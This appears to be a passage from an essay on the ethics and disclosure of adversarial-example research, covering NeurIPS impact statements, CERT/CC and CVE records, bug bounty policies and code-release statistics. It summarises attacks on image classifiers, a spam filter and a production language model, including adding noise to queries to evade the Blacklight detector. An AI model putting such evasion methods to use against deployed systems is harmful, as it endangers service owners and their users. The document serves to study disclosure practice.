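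The defence paper by Bashivan and colleagues contains both an open-ended impact section and a checklist. In the open-ended section, an appendix headed "Broader Impact", the researchers mention only benefits, such as more dependable networks. In the checklist, they answer "No" to the question about negative impacts because their work is meant to reduce vulnerabilities, but add their concern that new defences may encourage research into stronger attacks. They raised this possible harm only when asked directly, and did not discuss it in the paper itself. They also left in the template's instructions, including the request to delete them.

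NeurIPS still uses the checklist. In its current handbook for authors, it explains that the checklist also draws on its code of ethics, which covers the effects of research on society and the environment. NeurIPS (2025) confirmed in its answers to authors' questions that a section titled "broader impacts" is no longer compulsory. The checklist is still compulsory, and NeurIPS warns in its guidelines that it will reject papers without one before review. The checklist does not count towards the page limit.

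The format has also spread to language research. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences in that field, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version and expects authors to discuss their work's limitations and any potential positive or negative impacts on society. Under such a rule, researchers publishing a list like that of SNLI's giveaway words would have to consider how else readers might use it.

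### Ritual or reflection

Critics object that authors write such statements only because they have to. One researcher in the survey by Abuhamad and Rheault expected them to become "pro forma", because authors could take inspiration from earlier papers. Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." A third saw the requirement as one more burden on overworked researchers.

The great majority of the authors surveyed spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors repeated the conference's own sentence that the work had no foreseeable societal consequence, without giving a reason. Ashurst and colleagues found others who kept closely to the four points suggested in the template. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped, 92 per cent of respondents wanted examples, but examples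 also make copying easier.

But time and length are imperfect measures of thought. Authors who have worked on attacks for years may need only a few minutes to name the obvious misuse. Researchers outside English-speaking countries may also write short statements because writing in a foreign language takes more effort. Ashurst and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why papers from China had shorter statements than papers from the United States.

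Supporters reply that even a brief exercise makes researchers think about consequences they would otherwise overlook. Some survey respondents found the thought process the most valuable part, and one wrote that the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". The strongest evidence for this is that three quarters of the theory papers included some discussion, even though the conference had told theorists they could decline. Nanayakkara and colleagues also compare the statements with an earlier study of influential machine learning papers, which found that authors very rarely considered benefits or harms to society explicitly. The statements therefore contained material that papers had usually lacked.

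The rule allowed long discussions like the one in the GPT-3 paper, which covers misuse, fairness and energy consumption. The team included people whose main contribution was to analyse these questions. Few groups have such resources, and a company releasing a prominent model has reasons to discuss its risks that researchers publishing an ordinary paper do not. Even so, 16 per cent of those surveyed had sought outside support with their statements.

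None of this shows that the statements create a habit. Testing that would require following the same researchers over several years to see whether they consider harm earlier or choose different projects. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest doing this through interviews and comparisons between years. The 2020 data are not enough to tell, because they cover a single year and most authors seem to have written the statement at the end of their project, when it was too late to change the design. Hecht had advised them to start early, but the conference may have announced the rule too late for that.

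Authors also had little incentive to write careful statements. NeurIPS set no standard of quality, and Ashurst and colleagues argue that the process in many ways rewarded authors for doing as little as possible. Abuhamad and Rheault propose a prize for the best statement and workshops where researchers can discuss their work with people from other fields. A prize might encourage more careful writing, but it would not give researchers who publish an attack study the figures they need to estimate its marginal risk, such as the number of queries the new knowledge saves.

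Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues described faster attacks as a harm only in the section that the conference required, which suggests that the requirement prompted them to consider their result from a defender's point of view. But they did not work out how much their findings added to the low-frequency attacks they had cited one page earlier.

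## What counts as a vulnerability, and who can be told

The warning in *Hold me tight!* could reach only people who read the paper. In computer security, someone who finds a weakness can usually report it directly to whoever can repair it. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, examined how far this custom could extend to machine learning. They used CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

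The definition includes programming mistakes, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in a system's surroundings. Stickers on stop signs, for example, became a weakness of machine learning systems only when people began to build self-driving cars.

### What coordinated disclosure presupposes

Coordinated disclosure works well for a flaw in a web browser because the browser's developer can prepare an update, and users can check their version number and install it. The procedure requires an owner who can act on the report, an identifiable product, a possible fix and a time limit. The time limit depends on the fix because publication is delayed to give the owner time to prepare it.

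These conditions hold to very different degrees for three kinds of finding about image classifiers:

| | An input that fools one named service | A perturbation that fools most ImageNet models | A chart of margins by frequency for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The company running the service | Many, mostly unknown to the finder | Nobody who could act on the finding as a whole |
| Identifiable product | Yes | Only models that someone has published | No |
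| Possible fix | Easy for that input, partial for similar ones | Partial, model by model | Nothing to correct in the photographs |
| Time limit | Workable | No common fix to wait for | No fix to wait for |

It is hard to decide whether a single input matters. A mislabelled photograph of a dog violates no obvious security policy, but an indecent image that passes a content filter does. Spring and colleagues suggest that a classifier's policy might be an acceptable error rate, which an attacker exceeds by submitting inputs that would otherwise be rare. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) add in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that developers expect their models to make mistakes. A report of one missed email is of little use to the maker of a spam filter, but an easy way to get past the filter is worth reporting.

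Someone who finds a perturbation that fools many models doesn't know whom to tell. According to Spring and colleagues, there is no list of which products use which algorithms or models, and companies may refuse to disclose what they use because they regard it as intellectual property. The finder could write to the publishers of popular downloadable models, but not to every company that has built a product on a copy.

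The chart contains no input that fools a model. Small margins are conditions that make a violation easier, so they arguably fall under CERT/CC's definition, but the chart does not connect them to any particular system or policy. ImageNet's maintainers could do little about the low frequencies, because photographs hold most of their recognisable content there. The makers of a text dataset could act on a report about giveaway words such as those in SNLI, but other people would still have the old copies and the models trained on them.

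### A vulnerability in an algorithm

CERT/CC's note of March 2020, numbered VU#425163, concerned something even more general than a dataset. It covered every neural network classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure of repeatedly adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its error. CERT/CC stated the weakness formally. For a trained network $f(\hat{\theta}, \cdot)$ and an input $x$ with label $y$, an attacker can find an $x'$ such that

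$$\|x' - x\| < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat{\theta}, x') = y' \neq y,$$

where $\epsilon$ is arbitrary and the attacker chooses $y'$.

Taken literally, this is too strong, because $\epsilon$ can't be smaller than the image's margin. The practical problem is that the margin is often too small for people to notice the change.

CERT/CC's examples included a speech recognition system that transcribed a recording as whatever the attacker wanted, and glasses frames that made a face recognition system identify the wrong person. In a test on a closed course, stickers on the road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. The known attacks took from seconds to weeks to compute on ordinary machines. CERT/CC also said that attackers could use information about the training data, which is close to the concern Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expressed about dataset features.

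In the note, the weakness has a severity score of 0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Every component of the score is blank, so the 0 does not mean that CERT/CC considered the weakness harmless. Spring and colleagues, three of whom had also written the note, filled in the components for a reasonable worst case. They assumed that an attacker could automate the attack and carry it out over a network, without an account or any action by a user. They also assumed that the harm could spread from the model to the machine it controlled, for example by making a car crash. The resulting score was 10.0.

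They did not trust that result either, because a worst case is hard to define for an algorithm with so many uses, and they suspected that the scoring system was unsuitable. The same weakness could score 0 or 10, and neither number would help a company decide what to do about its own classifier.

CERT/CC had no specific solution to offer, so it gave general advice to people who build or run such systems. It recommended adversarial training, tests against known attacks, and other protections around the model in case it fails. It also warned that cleaning the inputs does not work against an attacker who knows about the cleaning. This advice is more useful than that in *Hold me tight!* because it names a method and a common mistake, but both reach only people who happen to read them.

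### An email filter with an owner

Eleven days after the note, on 30 March 2020, the US National Vulnerability Database published a record of a weakness in a machine learning product that did have an owner. The record has a CVE number, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures scheme that security teams use to track individual weaknesses. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes a problem in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter, in versions up to 8 September 2019. The filter wrote its scores into email headers. An attacker could collect these scores, use them to train a copy of the classifier, and study the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that would score better.

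This resembles an analysis of discriminative features, but it concerned one company's classifier, so Proofpoint could assess the claim and dispute parts of it. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company explained that the copied engine detected only spam, not viruses or other malware, and that the product did not use the score in question, an intermediate value, directly for blocking. It updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring to each recipient in real time, which Proofpoint said made it immune to this kind of copying. The company rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, but accepted that the problem affected all versions of Email Protection.

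Proofpoint could also offer its customers remedies. They could configure the filter to reject emails to non-existent addresses, so that other mail servers would not bounce them back to the sender with the scores attached, or they could remove the scores from the headers. These steps make it harder for an attacker to learn how the classifier works, though they don't make the classifier itself harder to fool. They are possible because Proofpoint's customers control the headers. Nobody has similar control over what people can learn from ImageNet, since anyone can download the pictures and repeat the measurements.

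The case had an owner, a product and at least a partial fix, but it is unclear whether the finders observed a time limit. Proofpoint describes its response as a reaction to the published record and mentions no earlier report. The record links to slides from the 2019 DerbyCon security conference, so details of the attack appear to have been public for months before the record was published.

Cattell and colleagues call this the first CVE record for a problem caused by a machine learning model. They find it less straightforward than an ordinary vulnerability because copying the model requires a great many emails and their scores. Flaws in systems that have an owner are not all treated the same way. When Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note, but the problem received no CVE number. A weakness in Apple's Face ID received one, and Apple fixed it by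 improving the machine learning models, though Spring and colleagues note that the company released no details.

### Which vendors accept adversarial examples

Many companies now invite reports through a vulnerability disclosure policy or a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 40 per cent ran a bug bounty programme and 36 per cent had no public way to report a weakness. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies.

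Only five policies mentioned adversarial examples, of which four accepted them and one excluded them. Piao and colleagues report this as an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, but the four policies come from less than 2 per cent of the companies studied. Microsoft describes such attacks as eligible and defines them as inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output from the model". Google, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face are among nine companies that actively encourage reports about AI, though they may still exclude particular types.

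A company whose policy does not mention adversarial examples might still accept a report of one because of its consequences. In 91 per cent of the policies that mention AI, vendors accept weaknesses defined by a broken security goal, such as access to another customer's data. Their reasons for excluding problems also mostly concern consequences and remedies. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably, and four considered the risk low. Two vendors, including OpenAI, excluded problems they could not patch. OpenAI wrote that some issues "cannot be fixed directly".

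These bug bounty rules would suit Guo and colleagues, who fooled Google's image-labelling service with an altered photograph, better than Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, whose chart of margins does not show an impact on a vendor's product. To submit their finding, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues would first have had to turn it into an attack on a particular service, which is what they worried someone else might do.

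The policies also change often. Piao and colleagues recorded 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, mostly to which products and weaknesses qualify. Microsoft made the most changes, so its rules in particular may now differ from those in the study.

### CVE numbers for algorithms and models

Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if weaknesses in machine learning routinely received CVE numbers. Security teams organise much of their work around these numbers. US rules require federal civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually understand "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which includes only weaknesses with a CVE number.

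The researchers first considered assigning a CVE number to an algorithm. MD5, a method for producing digital fingerprints of files, already had one, but it also has a standards organisation responsible for its specification. Gradient descent has no such organisation, and the researchers doubted that the people who wrote the original papers could take on that responsibility. They still concluded that the rules seemed to require a number for VU#425163. Computer arithmetic also has known errors, but programmers know how to avoid them, so each program that fails to do so gets its own number. Nobody knew how to train a network securely by gradient descent, so the number would go to the algorithm itself.

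Several people at CERT/CC disagreed. They preferred to treat the problem as a general category of weakness, partly because many organisations require their staff to fix anything with a CVE number promptly, and there was no fix to install.

The other possibility was to give a CVE number to each trained model. Spring and colleagues used the example of a T-shirt whose pattern stopped two object detectors from recognising the wearer as a person. Versions of both detectors trained on COCO, a public image dataset, were available to download. Naming the model and the threat made specific advice possible, such as requiring people to wear a uniform or using infrared cameras, which would be harder to fool with a pattern. But a popular model has many copies and variants to track, and Spring and colleagues feared that researchers might stop sharing models if a CVE number looked like a mark against their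 work.

Under this proposal, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues could have reported their findings about the pretrained networks they used to the maintainers of PyTorch, the source of those networks. The report would not have covered their claim about ImageNet itself. Spring and colleagues left open whether a training dataset should have a CVE number, and even if ImageNet had one, its maintainers would have had nothing to repair.

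### Telling the people who use the systems

In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper from November 2021, Dempsey and Grotto focus more on the organisations that adopt AI. They argue that too many of these organisations are unaware of AI's vulnerabilities, and that established practices for disclosing and managing vulnerabilities could make them take notice. They want US federal cybersecurity programmes to address AI's weaknesses explicitly, and AI governance to include cybersecurity. Such policies could prepare an organisation to act on a warning about image frequencies, but they would not by themselves make anyone responsible for a finding about a dataset.

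In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argue that disclosures should inform users and their security teams as well as vendors, because vendors often have no good fix. In one competition to make image classifiers more robust, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent and its training used over a billion additional images, yet attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Lohn and Hoffman compare users of such systems with organisations that still ran Windows XP without security updates and so had to manage the risk themselves.

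Their approach removes one common reason for keeping a weakness secret. The British government, for example, does not disclose vulnerabilities in software it considers vulnerable by design, because it sees no benefit in fixing one of them. Lohn and Hoffman warn that applying this reasoning to machine learning could leave users unaware of the risks in many systems. Users who can take other precautions, such as adding an independent sensor, benefit from knowing about a weakness that nobody can patch.

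Lohn and Hoffman also want disclosures to include working attacks, because a security team can't find a vulnerable model just by looking up a version number. They consider this less risky than releasing working attacks on ordinary software, since attacks on machine learning tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it could fail if a single video frame showed the launcher from the wrong angle. This argument is weaker for online services such as those DPAttack fooled, where the attacker controls every pixel and can keep trying.

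By this standard, the EPFL and ETH researchers addressed the right people when they asked practitioners to protect their classifiers. But nobody has a list of everyone who uses a model trained on ImageNet, so the only way to tell them all is to publish. Attackers find out at the same time, so users don't get the head start that coordinated disclosure would give a vendor.

### From vulnerabilities to flaws

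Cattell and colleagues propose a broader term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the model's stated intent and scope. Developers would state both in an extended model card, a document describing the model's purpose and limits. If people commonly used the model in ways the developer had not foreseen, the scope could grow to include those uses. Automated checks would help reproduce reported problems, and an independent panel would settle disputes between vendors and the people who report flaws.

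Under this proposal, whether small margins count as a flaw depends on what the developer promised. If the publisher of an ImageNet model promised that faint changes to an image would not affect the model's answers, a finder could report small margins at low frequencies as evidence against that promise. Without the promise, the finder would have little to report. The procedure also applies to one model at a time, so a finding about a dataset would still have no designated recipient.

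Cattell and colleagues write that people often give adversarial examples low priority because simple techniques such as JPEG compression can defeat them. Such techniques work less well against low-frequency attacks like the one by Guo and colleagues, so knowing which frequencies matter weakens one reason for giving adversarial examples low priority. The reporting procedure was unproven when AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* was written. *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* explains that the original paper did not discuss the procedure's drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested it.

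*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) presented a working reporting system based on a similarly broad idea of a flaw. The researchers had compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields in one of OpenAI's to 53 in one from MITRE, which manages the CVE scheme. The researchers also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness, so someone who finds a problem in several companies' models has to report it to each of them separately. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had already called for better ways to distribute such reports, citing attacks that work on several providers' systems.

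FLARE-AI replaces these forms with a single one that has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The reporter first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the system does not accept. The system then produces a report that other software can read. If the report names a model, the system suggests recipients, such as developers, security agencies and incident databases, and the reporter decides who receives it. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, partly because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

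FLARE-AI's design would suit a perturbation that fools several known models, since one report could go to all their developers. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) says that the demonstration version delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. It also describes FLARE-AI as a tool for general-purpose AI systems, which would not normally include a classifier trained only on ImageNet.

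A chart of margins might be reported on the form as a hazard, which Longpre and colleagues define as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A coordinator such as CERT/CC or an incident database could record it and warn others, which is more than a bug bounty programme would offer. But recipients are chosen automatically only if the report names an affected model, and the researchers leave to future work any flaws that spread through shared training data.

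## What researchers do before they publish

Researchers who have nobody to report a finding to can still decide whether to release their code, warn particular companies, delay publication, or drop the study. Several teams have counted how often published papers record such decisions. The teams don't report analyses of dataset features separately, and only some of their figures concern adversarial examples.

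### How often authors release code

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined the 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences published from 2019 to 2021 at four leading computer security conferences: the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and USENIX Security. Researchers made the source code public for 51 per cent of these papers.

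This figure covers more than adversarial examples. About half of the papers (52 per cent) dealt with evasion attacks, the category that includes them, and others dealt with threats such as poisoned training data. Most of the papers (63 per cent) used images. All of them came from security conferences, whereas *Hold me tight!* appeared at a machine learning conference.

Only 20 per cent of the papers included experiments on real machine learning systems, so most of the other authors would have had no owner of a running service to warn.

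Apruzzese and colleagues accept that authors may have good reasons to withhold code, but suspect that many are afraid of criticism. They give the example of DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences. Its published evaluation was flawed, and other researchers found some of the flaws because they could inspect the code. The example shows what readers lose when authors withhold code, but not why authors do so, and the explanation about fear remains a conjecture.

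### Disclosure in research on language models

Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) looked at disclosure as well as code in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*. They searched a public archive for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", and collected 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language-processing models. They looked for an ethics section in each paper. If there was none, they read the parts where authors usually discuss consequences, then searched the whole text for words such as "ethic", "malicious" and "disclose".

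They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers and no report of coordinated disclosure in any. The code was unavailable for 29 papers, or 36 per cent. Their list of papers shows that 24 offered no code and five linked to an empty repository or a dead page.

Of the 33 papers on the list that cover adversarial attacks, rather than backdoors or recovering private data, 11 discuss ethics, 8 mention misuse and 23 provide code. None of the five papers from 2019 and 2020 discusses ethics, compared with 11 of the 28 later ones. Conferences began to ask for such discussions around the time of this change.

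Authors released code more often for attacks than for defences. Of the 24 papers that present an attack, 20 provide code, compared with 3 of the 9 that present only a defence. Developers may therefore find it easier to download a text attack than a defence against it, though these numbers are small.

All eight papers in the sample that mention misuse still provide code. This is unsurprising for OpenAttack, whose purpose was to present an open-source toolkit of attacks. Another 12 papers provide code for an attack without mentioning misuse. They include *Query-efficient textual adversarial example generation for black-box attacks* (Yu, Chen and He, 2024), which offers the kind of efficiency gain that worried Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues.

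Lent and colleagues' coding may miss some authors' concerns. They record no mention of misuse in a 2019 attack paper by Wallace and colleagues, presumably the one on universal triggers, but that paper names fake news detectors as possible targets. Authors may also have written to a company without saying so in the paper, so the absence of disclosure reports does not prove that nobody disclosed anything.

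The choice of models partly explains the lack of disclosure. Many of the researchers attacked small models they had trained themselves, or older ones that anyone can download, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Lent and colleagues argue that disclosure was still possible for BERT and RoBERTa, because Google and Meta maintain official versions. They add that even papers on OpenAI's proprietary models do not clearly state whether the authors told the company.

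Authors also disagree about whether their work carries any risk. Some wrote that nobody could misuse the defences they presented, and one group described its work as morally noble. Another group warned that attackers could study its defence to get round it.

### Disclosure in computer security as a whole

Telling the owner of a vulnerable system is more established in the rest of computer security. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers that the same four conferences published in 2024. Three researchers coded the first 30 papers together. Two then worked independently in batches of 30, comparing notes after each batch, until they had covered 460. One person coded each remaining paper, and the lead researcher checked a random 10 per cent of the total.

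Of the papers examined, 257, or 22 per cent, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. The share ranged from 16 per cent at CCS to 28 per cent at USENIX Security. These percentages don't measure how many authors met an obligation to disclose, because many papers presented proofs, better designs or methods for finding flaws, and had no specific vulnerability to report.

The same applies to the 839 papers, or 73 per cent, that did not discuss ethics. Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038, or about 21 per cent. An analysis of a public image dataset would normally belong to the second group.

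| Sample | Papers | Share on adversarial examples | Discuss ethics | Mention disclosure | Provide code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apruzzese and colleagues | 88 | At most 52% | – | – | 51% |
| Lent and colleagues, all papers | 80 | 41% | 49% | 0% | 64% |
| Lent and colleagues, adversarial attacks only | 33 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 70% |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 1,154 | Not separated | 27% | 22% | – |

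Published papers can't show which studies researchers abandoned. Sri Ramulu and colleagues therefore also interviewed 24 security researchers, some of whom had served as reviewers or on ethics committees. Several had given up ideas because they saw no ethical way to carry them out. One had wanted to reproduce sophisticated cyberattacks but doubted it was acceptable on a university network. Another avoided publishing findings about companies' questionable marketing claims because doing so could damage the companies' business.

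Such decisions mean that counts of papers underestimate how much researchers hold back. The interviews cannot show by how much, because the interviewees had agreed to talk about ethics and probably cared about it more than most researchers. They confirm that finding the right recipient for a disclosure is difficult even for ordinary software. One researcher said, "Sometimes you don't even know the library which is affected".

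A review from outside the field of adversarial examples suggests that researchers often do little about the risks they recognise. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) covered 54 papers presenting language-model agents that break into computer systems. Of these papers, 57 per cent acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15 per cent reported a concrete measure against this. Safeguards for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment, were described in 91 per cent. The case for precautions is stronger for these agents than for a chart of margins, because each agent is a finished tool that someone could use against a new target.

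### Testing an attack on someone else's service

The choice is more pressing when researchers attack a live service, because it has an owner and other customers. Liu and colleagues' DPAttack fooled image-labelling services run by Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. In an ethics section, they explain their precautions and name four groups their work might affect: the companies, the researchers behind academic defences, the people pictured in the datasets, and the research community and society.

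The researchers kept the number and rate of their queries low to avoid slowing the services for others or causing high computing costs. They used properly registered accounts and paid where the services charged. They acknowledge that their tests may have broken terms of service that forbid reverse engineering or automated testing, but they considered a limited violation necessary to learn how vulnerable real systems are.

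These precautions protected the companies and their customers during the tests, but they don't protect against an attacker who reads the paper afterwards. The small number of queries made the tests less of a burden, but it would also make a real attack cheaper and harder to notice.

Liu and colleagues also found a way around Blacklight, a defence that looks for series of similar queries. Their original attack often set it off, so they added random noise to each query to stop the queries from producing matching fingerprints. Detection fell to zero, and the attack's success rate within 100 queries rose from 24.5 to 43 per cent. Blacklight's developers are known, so researchers in this position can notify them before publishing, and the developers can try to improve the defence. But the method fits into one short formula, so once it is published, withholding the code would hardly delay a competent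 attacker.

### When the recipient can act

Notification achieves more when the recipient can reduce the risk. Lent and colleagues point to *Stealing part of a production language model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) as a good example. The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI and published after it had reduced the risk. OpenAI controlled the service, so it could use the delay to act before potential attackers read the details.

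A dataset's maintainers can sometimes act too. When researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and text from the web, its creators took it offline. This did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Lent and colleagues note that each developer had to decide whether to retrain a model or accept the risk that it would produce illegal images. For ImageNet's low-frequency patterns, the maintainers would have nothing comparable to remove.

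Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. For a freely available model, they suggest writing to its authors or opening an issue on the platform that hosts it, such as GitHub or Hugging Face. If this is impossible, they say researchers should consider who else needs to know, decide whether to publish and explain their reasoning in the paper.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues could have followed this advice for the pretrained networks they measured. Doing so would have achieved less than the report to OpenAI did, because the maintainers would have had to retrain the networks rather than patch them.

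The work also grows with the number of models. Liu and colleagues evaluated more than 15 model designs. Lent and colleagues point out that researchers cannot automate personal contact with each organisation the way they can automate experiments on many models.

### What each precaution costs other researchers

Authors can combine several of these measures, and each affects how easily others can check the result.

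| Decision | Example | Effect on reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | The query-limited attacks by Ilyas and colleagues | Others can run the attack directly, as long as the code remains available |
| Release only part of the material | EMBER, which describes malware files without including them | Others can train a classifier, but need the original files to test altered programs |
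| Notify the owner and wait | The report to OpenAI by Carlini and colleagues | Others see the result later and may be unable to repeat it once the owner has changed the service |
| Release an attack with a tested defence | The feature-level attack by Casper and colleagues | Others can check both parts if the authors provide enough detail |
| Withhold the code or restrict access | Four of the 54 papers reviewed by Happe and Cito | Others must rebuild the work or depend on the authors' permission |
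| Abandon the study or leave it unpublished | Decisions described in the interviews by Sri Ramulu and colleagues | Others have nothing to check |

Full release is usual in the sample of adversarial text attack papers, but few papers release a defence with the attack. Lent and colleagues classify only two of the 33 as contributing both. More papers probably include some protection, because Lent and colleagues classified each paper by its title and abstract and so did not count defences that appear only later in the text.

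Restricting access is rare among the offensive-agent papers as well. Researchers withheld their code or limited access for security reasons in 7 per cent of the papers and released it in 39 per cent. In a further 11 per cent, they published the prompts that direct the agent but not the full code. In the remaining 43 per cent, they did not say whether others could obtain the code. Researchers seldom explain a decision to withhold code, so readers cannot tell whether they were being cautious or careless.

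Withholding the code for a feature analysis would mainly hinder people who want to check the analysis. One reviewer of *Hold me tight!* asked whether the frequency pattern was an artefact of DeepFool. With the published code, anyone can test this by repeating the measurements with a different algorithm. Without the code, they would have to rebuild the filtering, the training and the restricted search, and would not know whether a different result came from the new algorithm or from a mistake in the reconstruction. An attacker would lose less, because the paper already describes which frequencies have small margins.

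When researchers delay publication, they lose time and defenders go without useful information. Delay can still be worthwhile for ordinary software. Lent and colleagues cite the security company Rapid7, which reported that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. A vendor can reduce that danger by preparing a patch in advance, but a feature analysis has no vendor to prepare one.

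### What security conferences now require

Security conferences have become stricter about these decisions, partly because of a study of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Without the developers' consent, the researchers tested whether they could introduce vulnerabilities into the project. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, but the researchers later withdrew it. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, their institutional review board had decided that the work was not research on human subjects.

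Such boards mainly protect people who take part in studies, and many lack the expertise to assess technical security work, so their approval is little evidence that publishing an attack is wise. Leading security conferences have since set up their own ethics committees, but in 2024 none of the four required every paper to discuss ethics, and CCS gave authors only minimal guidance.

Happe and Cito compared the rules for 2026. USENIX Security now requires every paper to have a separate ethics section. Authors must identify the people and organisations their work affects, weigh its benefits and harms, and explain why they decided to proceed. They must also describe how they reduce the harms or, if they offer no remedy, list the remaining risks.

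The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires an ethics section in every paper, but it asks for an analysis of harms and for mitigations only in some cases. Both conferences expect coordinated disclosure where it applies and may reject a paper that does not comply. NDSS asks authors to "proactively anticipate and address potential negative consequences" of publishing their research as well as conducting it.

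The USENIX rule suits a finding about a dataset better than a requirement to notify a vendor would. It lets authors state that no complete fix exists, as long as they say which risks remain and why they decided to publish anyway. The statement in *Hold me tight!* would probably not be enough, because it doesn't weigh the harm against the benefit or explain what risk would remain once practitioners had protected their classifiers.

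These rules apply to security conferences, so they don't cover an analysis submitted to NeurIPS, which uses its own checklist. It is also too early to know whether the rules change what researchers do. Happe and Cito call their sample a baseline because most of its papers predate the 2026 requirements. Reviewers also depend heavily on what authors choose to tell them. One researcher interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues doubted that a reviewer could tell whether authors had acted ethically, but added, "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up".

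## Whether such analyses should be published

USENIX Security now asks authors to explain why they are publishing work that leaves some risk in place. For an analysis of dataset features, the argument for holding back rests on five premises:

1. The analysis gives attackers knowledge they did not have.
2. This knowledge makes attacks much cheaper.
3. Cost is what holds attackers back.
4. Defenders gain less from the analysis than attackers do.
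5. Withholding the analysis would keep the knowledge from attackers.

The argument against publishing depends on all five premises. If attackers already have easier methods, a more efficient way to produce adversarial examples changes little, and if they can repeat the measurements themselves, withholding the analysis protects nobody. Even if all five hold, someone might still favour publication because the analysis helps explain how networks learn.

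### What attackers already had

For ImageNet, the attacks were published before the analysis that could explain them. Guo and colleagues confined black-box attacks to low frequencies in 2018, and Sharma and colleagues compared frequency bands in 2019. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues said their analysis could explain the success of the attacks in three earlier papers: Sharma's, a 2019 paper by Tsuzuku and Sato, and a 2020 paper on GeoDA, a black-box attack. Two of the four people who wrote the warning about more efficient attacks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, had also worked on GeoDA.

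An attacker who had read those papers already knew where to search on ImageNet. The 2020 paper added an explanation, found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 also use fine patterns, and gave a way to look for weak directions in other datasets. This method is of limited use to an attacker. Measuring margins with DeepFool requires a network whose gradients the attacker can calculate, and someone who has such a network can already attack it directly and try the results on the real target.

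Later attacks do not seem to have depended on the measurements either, since both 2026 attacks found their search directions without them. Someone may still have used the 2020 results, but these two examples show that attacks kept improving by other methods.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same result, or that their paper adds little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should set both arguments aside and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also recommend judging a line of research as a whole, because later work can remove a weakness that made an early result seem harmless. For example, critics of OpenAI's decision to delay the release of GPT-2 argued that its text was too hard to direct for use in disinformation campaigns, but researchers soon built models that users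 could steer with details such as an article's title.

This rule makes sense for unpublished papers. If every group expects its rivals to publish, no group holds back, even if all of them would prefer restraint. The rule is less convincing for papers that are already public, because no decision in 2020 could have made the 2018 attack unavailable.

Judging the whole line of research also changes which benefits count. Low-frequency research gave attackers something new, so the first premise holds for the field even though it mostly fails for the 2020 paper. But the same research showed that the best defences from a 2017 competition had relied on perturbations being fine-grained. Anyone arguing that the field should not have published this research would have to show that defenders did not need that discovery.

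### Whether fewer queries make a cheaper attack

Low-frequency searches saved Guo and colleagues a few thousand to about 10,000 queries per image. That is a large share of the total, but only $7 to $24 at Clarifai's prices. Whether this saving matters to an attacker depends on the attack's other costs.

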